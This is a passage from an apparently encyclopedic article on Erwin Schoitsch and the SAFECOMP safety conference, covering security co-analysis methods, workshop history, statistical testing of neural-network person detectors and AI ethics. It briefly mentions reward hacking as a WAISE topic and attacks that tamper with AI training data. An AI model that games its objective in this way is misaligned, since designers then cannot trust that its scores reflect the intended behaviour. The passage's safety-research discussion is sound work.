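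This caution makes the method easier to reconcile with the 2015 article, also co-written by Schmittner and Schoitsch, which ruled out any meaningful measure of how likely an attack is. The scores can't support a claim like one explosion in 20,000 years, but they can help engineers decide what to discuss first.

The method also inherits a limit from the original technique, which examines one cause at a time and can therefore miss attacks in several stages. In the 2014 paper's worked example, a measuring device on an engine test stand, an attacker who poses as the device can intercept login details. Schmittner and colleagues rated the severity as "insignificant" because the theft does no immediate harm, but they acknowledged that the stolen details could be the first step of a further attack. The worst outcome in the same table is the destruction of the engine and the test stand. Schmittner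 and colleagues suggested combining the method with attack trees, diagrams of the steps that lead to an attacker's goal. Their scoring also covers only human attackers, so it leaves out viruses that spread by themselves.

Schoitsch continued to work on safety and security co-analysis. In *A Case Study of FMVEA and CHASSIS as Safety and Security Co-Analysis*, Schmittner, Ma and colleagues (2015) applied FMVEA and CHASSIS, two methods for assessing safety and security together, to an automotive system. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) cited this work as one of the field's empirical comparisons.

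### Workshop chair and conference co-chair

Ortmeier was SAFECOMP's workshop chair in 2014. Schoitsch held the post in Trondheim in 2016, when Skavhaug was general chair, and signed the preface to that year's workshop volume of *Computer safety reliability and security*. The organisers accepted seven workshop proposals, but only four workshops attracted enough good papers or invited talks to be included in the proceedings. Those four published 30 full papers, 13 of them in DECSoS.

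Schoitsch held his highest known position at SAFECOMP in 2017, when the conference met in Trento. The front matter of that year's volume of *Computer safety reliability and security* lists him and Stefano Tonetta of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler as co-chairs of both the conference and its programme, and Schoitsch as workshop chair. The local organising committee came entirely from Tonetta's foundation, so Schoitsch probably worked more on the papers and workshops than on the venue. Five workshops went ahead that year, with 39 regular papers.

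### Open discussion or project publicity

The workshops have different criteria from the main conference. In 2012 Schoitsch and Skavhaug invited work in progress, industry reports and research project reports, the last "as part of the required dissemination". EU projects have to make their results known, and can do so through workshop papers. In the 2016 preface Schoitsch added that the organisers encouraged topics likely to cause controversy. Papers were still reviewed, and by 2017 at least three independent reviewers had to read each one.

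There is good reason to suspect that DECSoS served as publicity. DECOS paid for the early workshops, and in 2014 the co-hosts included five projects from ARTEMIS, a European research programme for embedded systems. Eight of that year's ten papers came from three of these projects, among them EMC², which had 97 partners and a budget of about 100 million euros. In their introduction, the chairs promised that another co-host, MBAT, would bring "higher quality embedded systems at lower price", which sounds promotional. Schoitsch co-wrote the EMC² paper and sat on the 15-member committee that reviewed submissions, though he may not have reviewed his own.

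The organisers argue that engineers need somewhere to discuss unfinished work, and that projects building on each other's results should meet. Schoitsch, one of the organisers, reported "fruitful discussions" among about 30 participants in 2014, and a group of that size does make discussion possible.

The papers are better evidence. In 2014 Sayali Salvi and three colleagues described a way to deal with false alarms from code analysis tools, the problem Rainer had reported at SAFECOMP in 1993. For each alarm, a second tool searches for a test that reproduces the error. If it finds one, the error is real, and if it covers every case without finding one, the alarm was false. Otherwise, a person still has to check the alarm. All four authors worked for the companies that made the two tools, and the work was part of MBAT, so the paper was certainly publicity. But it also described a specific method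 that other engineers could question, and reported its limits and some preliminary results.

Papers like this suggest that DECSoS could provide both publicity and useful discussion. It is harder to judge how selective the workshops were, because Schoitsch's prefaces for 2016 and 2017 give the number of papers accepted but not the number rejected.

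## Machine learning and AI, 2018 to 2026

Most of the methods described so far assume that engineers can write down what a program should do and then check the program against that description. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts many internal numbers, called weights, until the program's answers match a set of examples, and nobody writes the rules the program follows. SAFECOMP had a paper on neural networks in 2003, but AI has been a regular subject there only since 2018.

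### Why learned components are hard to assess

Suppose a factory has a robot arm that could injure anyone who walks up to it, and a neural network stops the arm when it detects a person on camera. This is a safety function like the reactor's shutdown system, so it can be given the same target of failing on at most one demand in 2,000, where a demand is a person walking into the robot's area.

An engineer can specify the reactor's shutdown system exactly, with a rule that the valve must close above a certain temperature. For a neural network that detects people in images, no such rule defines which combinations of pixels are a person. The training examples stand in for the specification, and they are always incomplete. If they include nobody crouching behind a large box, engineers can't know how the network will respond to someone who is. They can still specify part of the behaviour, for example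 that a person must not disappear when the picture gets slightly darker. Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki wrote about improving safety with such partial specifications in the 2019 workshop volume of *Computer safety reliability and security*.

Code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run, also loses most of its value for neural networks. In an ordinary program, low coverage is a warning because an untested branch may contain a mistake. But a typical neural network performs nearly the same arithmetic for every picture, so one photograph of an empty floor can run nearly all of the code without testing whether the network recognises people. The network's learned behaviour is stored in its weights, which are hard for people to interpret.

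That leaves mainly statistical evidence, which means showing the network many people and counting how many it misses. Functional safety has always used statistics for parts that wear out, but a network's misses are different because the same picture normally gives the same answer every time. Three copies of the network would all miss the same person, so voting wouldn't help. The randomness comes from who walks past the camera and in what light.

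### What a clean test proves

Suppose the network detects all N people in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ᴺ. To get an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence, find the miss rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

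p ≈ 3/N.

Supporting the robot's target of one miss in 2,000 therefore takes 6,000 trials without a miss. If the true rate were one in 2,000 or worse, at most one such test in twenty would finish without a miss. A single miss would raise the number of trials needed to about 9,500. Supporting the strictest figure that IEC 61508 allows, one in 100,000, would take 300,000 trials without a miss.

The calculation requires independent trials, so 6,000 video frames of one man crossing the floor count for little more than one trial. It also requires that the engineers did not use the test pictures to train or tune the network, and that the test resembles real use, with the same mix of people, clothing and lighting.

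This last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the engineers ran all 6,000 trials in good light, where the network misses one person in 2,000 at most. In winter, low sun shines into the camera during a tenth of all approaches, and the network then misses one person in 50. The overall miss rate is

0.9 × 1/2,000 + 0.1 × 1/50 = 0.00245,

or about one in 400, five times the target. The bound of 3/N was correct for the conditions in the test, but it did not cover low sun. If a tenth of the trials had taken place in low sun, the engineers would have expected about 12 misses among those 600 and would almost certainly have noticed the problem. But somebody had to think of low sun first.

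According to SAIAD, a workshop series on safe AI, neural networks quickly perform significantly worse when their environment changes. Retraining the network on winter pictures may help, but it also changes the weights, so the 6,000 earlier trials tested a different network. Security updates cause the same problem for assessors, as Amorim and colleagues pointed out in 2015.

### WAISE and the turn to autonomous systems

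SAFECOMP's main forum for these problems has been the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE), first held in Västerås on 18 September 2018. Its organisers were Huascar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Orlando Avila-García of the company Atos, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. The call for papers, preserved in Faria's *WAISE 2018* (2018), singled out the combination of autonomy and "inscrutability" as a challenge in safety-critical applications such as self-driving vehicles and assistive robots.

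The organisers wanted to bring together people who rarely met. Their steering committee included Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Philip Koopman, who specialises in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon. The topics included certification and safety standards, as well as subjects from AI research such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

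Theodorou again co-chaired WAISE at its second edition in 2019, with Zakaria Chihani, Simos Gerasimou and Guillaume Charpiat. It was the largest of that year's five workshops, with 13 of the 34 papers in the volume, while DECSoS had eight. The main conference's theme was the safety and security of autonomous systems, according to SafeComp's *38th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security*.

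Schoitsch was not among the organisers of WAISE in either year. He was the conference's workshop chair in 2018, so he probably handled the proposal, but there is no evidence that the idea was his.

By 2025, when the conference met in Stockholm, AI had spread well beyond WAISE. All three keynotes that KTH listed dealt with AI or automation. Marc Duranton spoke about computing in which AI meets the physical world, Sebastian Hallensleben about European AI standards, and Mary Cummings about the shortcomings of academic research, based on data on California's self-driving cars. Hallensleben and Cummings then joined Ibrahim Habli and Rafia Inam for a panel called "AI Under the Law", on building systems that are safe, trustworthy and compliant. The organisers counted 198 people at the conference and its workshops, 140 of them at the conference itself.

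The ninth WAISE took place in Valencia in September 2026. SafeComp also lists two new workshops on AI: ORCAS, about overreliance on AI in safety-critical work, and DAIES, about dependable AI in embedded systems. A paper in SafeComp's *DAIES Workshop Tentative Program* appraises the functional safety of large language models in cars. Two of its four authors, Habli and Robert Palin, also wrote a paper on automotive safety cases for the 2010 conference.

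### The programmes of 2010 and 2026

The titles of the main conference papers give a rough measure of the change. The count below covers papers in the regular sessions and excludes keynotes, position papers and workshops. A title counts if it contains "AI", "machine learning" or "ML", or names a learning method or type of learned model, such as reinforcement learning, a neural network or a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks).

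| Year | Papers | "AI" or "machine learning" in the title | Also counting named methods and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 2026 | 23 | 8 | 10 |

The 2010 titles come from dblp's *29th SAFECOMP 2010*, the 2018 titles from that year's volume of *Computer safety reliability and security*, and the 2026 titles from SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program*. The table leaves out a 2026 paper on 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of reconstructing a scene from photographs, which its authors evaluated for editing artificial driving scenes. I excluded it because the method's name describes a way of representing scenes, although the method does fit numbers to images. A looser rule would include the paper and bring the 2026 count to 11.

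Titles are an imperfect guide, since a paper on automated driving may discuss neural networks throughout without naming them in its title, and authors may put "AI" in a title because it is fashionable. Three of the ten papers in 2026 use learning as a tool, to extract requirements from safety standards, choose which tests to run first and adapt fault tolerance in networked medical devices. The other seven are about the safety or performance of AI itself. AI was less common among the 30 position papers, where eight titles meet the same rule. Still, the rise from none of 34 papers to ten of 23 is too large to be an accident of wording.

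The technical questions changed, as the use of the word "coverage" illustrates. Two papers in 2010 were about test coverage of program code, including "100% Coverage for Safety-Critical Software". In 2026 Thomas Stefani and colleagues wrote about coverage of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the robot's camera, the tests would need to include conditions such as low sun, crouching people and reflective clothing. Full coverage is difficult because such conditions combine in an enormous number of ways, and no list of them is certain to be complete.

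### Schoitsch's posts from 2018

Schoitsch's most regular post in these years was workshop chair. He held it alone in 2018 and shared it with Ilir Gashi of City, University of London in 2019. In 2024 he was one of three chairs for workshops and special sessions, according to that year's SafeComp call for papers. SafeComp's 2026 leaflet (2025) again lists him as the only workshop chair. He also helped edit the workshop volumes of 2024 (Ceccarelli, Trapp and colleagues, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops*, 2024) and 2025 (Törngren, Gallina and colleagues, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops*, 2025).

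Schoitsch's role in 2023 is less clear. AIT Austrian Institute of Technology's *SAFECOMP 2023* lists him as co-chair of the international programme committee. But SafeComp's 2023 call for papers lists Jérémie Guiochet and Stefano Tonetta as programme chairs, and Schoitsch as workshop chair with Matthieu Roy and one of 54 ordinary members of the programme committee. The proceedings are consistent with the call. According to researchr, Guiochet, Tonetta and the publication chair, Friedemann Bitsch, edited the main volume, and Schoitsch and Roy joined them only for the workshop volume.

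AIT's record is therefore almost certainly wrong. Somebody may have swapped two entries, because AIT's separate record of DECSoS 2023 lists Schoitsch as an ordinary committee member of the workshop he normally chairs. Wolfgang Ehrenberger and Janusz Górski were also on the 2023 programme committee, thirty years after all three worked on the conference in Poznań.

A workshop chair has some influence over which subjects SAFECOMP covers. For Valencia, organisers had to send a two- to three-page proposal describing the workshop's scope, audience, history and review process. ERCIM News printed the call with Schoitsch as the contact.

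The workshops' committees rejected a smaller share of papers than the main conference's. According to Schoitsch's 2019 preface, the workshops accepted 32 of 43 regular papers, or 74 per cent. They accepted 36 of 64 in 2024 and 43 of 61 in 2025, the latter according to AIT's record of *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops* (2025). The main conference accepted 20 of 63 in 2018, or 32 per cent.

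At the main conference in 2026, Schoitsch chaired a session on engineering safety systems. Its two papers covered a hazard analysis method and the risks to Europe's undersea data cables, so neither was about AI.

### The 21st DECSoS

DECSoS took up AI more gradually than WAISE. In 2019 Uwe Becker described ways to make neural networks in medical devices safer. The networks mostly gave guidance or proposed a change of settings, but internal errors or external disturbances could cause wrong conclusions. SafeComp's 2024 programme for the 19th DECSoS listed a paper by Becker on detecting and mitigating errors in neural networks, along with one on lane detection for autonomous vehicles.

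The 21st DECSoS took place in Valencia on 22 September 2026, according to SafeComp's *21st International Workshop on Dependable Smart Embedded Cyber-Physical Systems*. Schoitsch and Skavhaug opened it with an overview of European research projects, six of which co-hosted the workshop. Ten papers followed in four sessions, on checking critical software, the reliability of autonomous systems, cybersecurity, and offshore and maritime applications. AI or machine learning appears in three of the ten titles, a smaller share than at the main conference. The programme also included a half-hour plenary discussion before lunch, "Functional Safety and AI".

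One of the three, by Jeanne Pulvermüller, Tobias Polly and Patrik Feth, is about how to assess statistically the performance of a learned person detector as a safety function. As with the robot and its camera, the assessor has to decide what counts as one independent trial and whether the people in the test resemble those in the factory. The title begins with "Towards", so the authors evidently didn't regard the question as settled.

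Abdelkader Magdy Shaaban, Sebastian Chlup and Christoph Schmittner addressed the security of AI under Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks, including tampering with their training data. They turned the article into rules for ThreatGet, a tool that searches a model of a system for threats, and drew on MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. For the robot, such a rule might flag that an outside supplier can alter the training pictures without anyone checking them.

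Schmittner had also led the work on FMVEA, the 2014 method that added attacks to failure analysis. Unlike that kind of manual analysis, written rules can easily be run again whenever the design changes. But they find only the kinds of attack that somebody has already described, and a system that passes every rule may still fail to detect people when the sun is low.

### Schoitsch's views on AI

Schoitsch set out his views most fully in a 2020 introduction to a group of articles in ERCIM News. He was worried about three kinds of system: machines that must decide in dangerous situations with no good outcome, such as a car about to crash; software that helps courts, employers or governments judge people, possibly unfairly; and systems that produce information nobody can prove true or false, which could influence elections.

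He argued that engineers could analyse older technology because its algorithms were predictable and deterministic, while deep learning was not explainable and its training data was not necessarily fair. The point about explanation is sound, but determinism does not distinguish older technology from deep learning. A trained network can give the same answer to the same picture every time and still be unpredictable in practice, because nobody knows in advance which pictures it will get wrong.

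Schoitsch held that public acceptance of autonomous systems depends on trust, which is an ethical matter as well as a technical one. He used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to show why simple rules are not enough. A robot forbidden to harm people may face a choice between two harms, as a robot surgeon does whenever it operates. He doubted that any practical set of laws could guarantee safe coexistence in every foreseeable situation, and concluded that "we have to look at the humans behind the AI and robots".

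This led him to ethically aligned design, an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE. It asks designers to put human rights and wellbeing ahead of narrow goals such as productivity, and it proposed a certificate for systems designed this way. Schoitsch saw an obstacle from his own field of standardisation, where international discussions of standards for AI and the Internet of Things had shown that even the definition of human rights differs between cultures and legal systems. He suggested concentrating on "easier" issues within "our cultural environment". That is practical advice for a European project, but an international standard also has to work for countries that define human rights differently.

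The same ideas appear in the DECSoS texts he writes with Skavhaug, though AI became a topic there late. In their 2019 introduction, they discussed systems that were "open, adaptive and highly automated" and asked whether the Internet of Things was a megatrend or hype. They mentioned neural networks only when summarising Becker's paper. In SafeComp's call for the 2026 workshop, they named trustworthiness as a new focus and listed functional safety in systems with AI-based elements as an open question. A similar announcement in ERCIM News also called for papers on standardisation, certification and ethically aligned design.

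None of these texts explains how an assessor would decide whether a design is ethically aligned, and none gives a figure comparable to the robot's one miss in 2,000. The closest thing to a procedure is a checklist in *Engineering Secure Trustworthy and Ethically Sound AI Based Computer Systems*, an article by Ghafourian, Tauber and colleagues, with Schoitsch as the last of six authors. The article proposes that companies answer five questions at the start of an industrial project: whether it handles sensitive personal data, makes it easier to monitor employees, changes their work or hours, affects health and safety, or includes AI that may affect them. If any answer is yes, the company must involve its works council, the body that represents the employees.

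TC7 was already familiar with checklists, and this one usefully attaches a definite consequence to a yes answer. Ghafourian and colleagues also want a large language model to generate lists tailored to each project and to the user's knowledge of the standards. That would make it harder for a second person to review the choice of questions, and this review is the safeguard in Part 7 of IEC 61508. A language model is itself a learned component without a complete specification, so somebody would have to check whether it had left out an important question. The article presents the tool as a vision and reports no trial of it.
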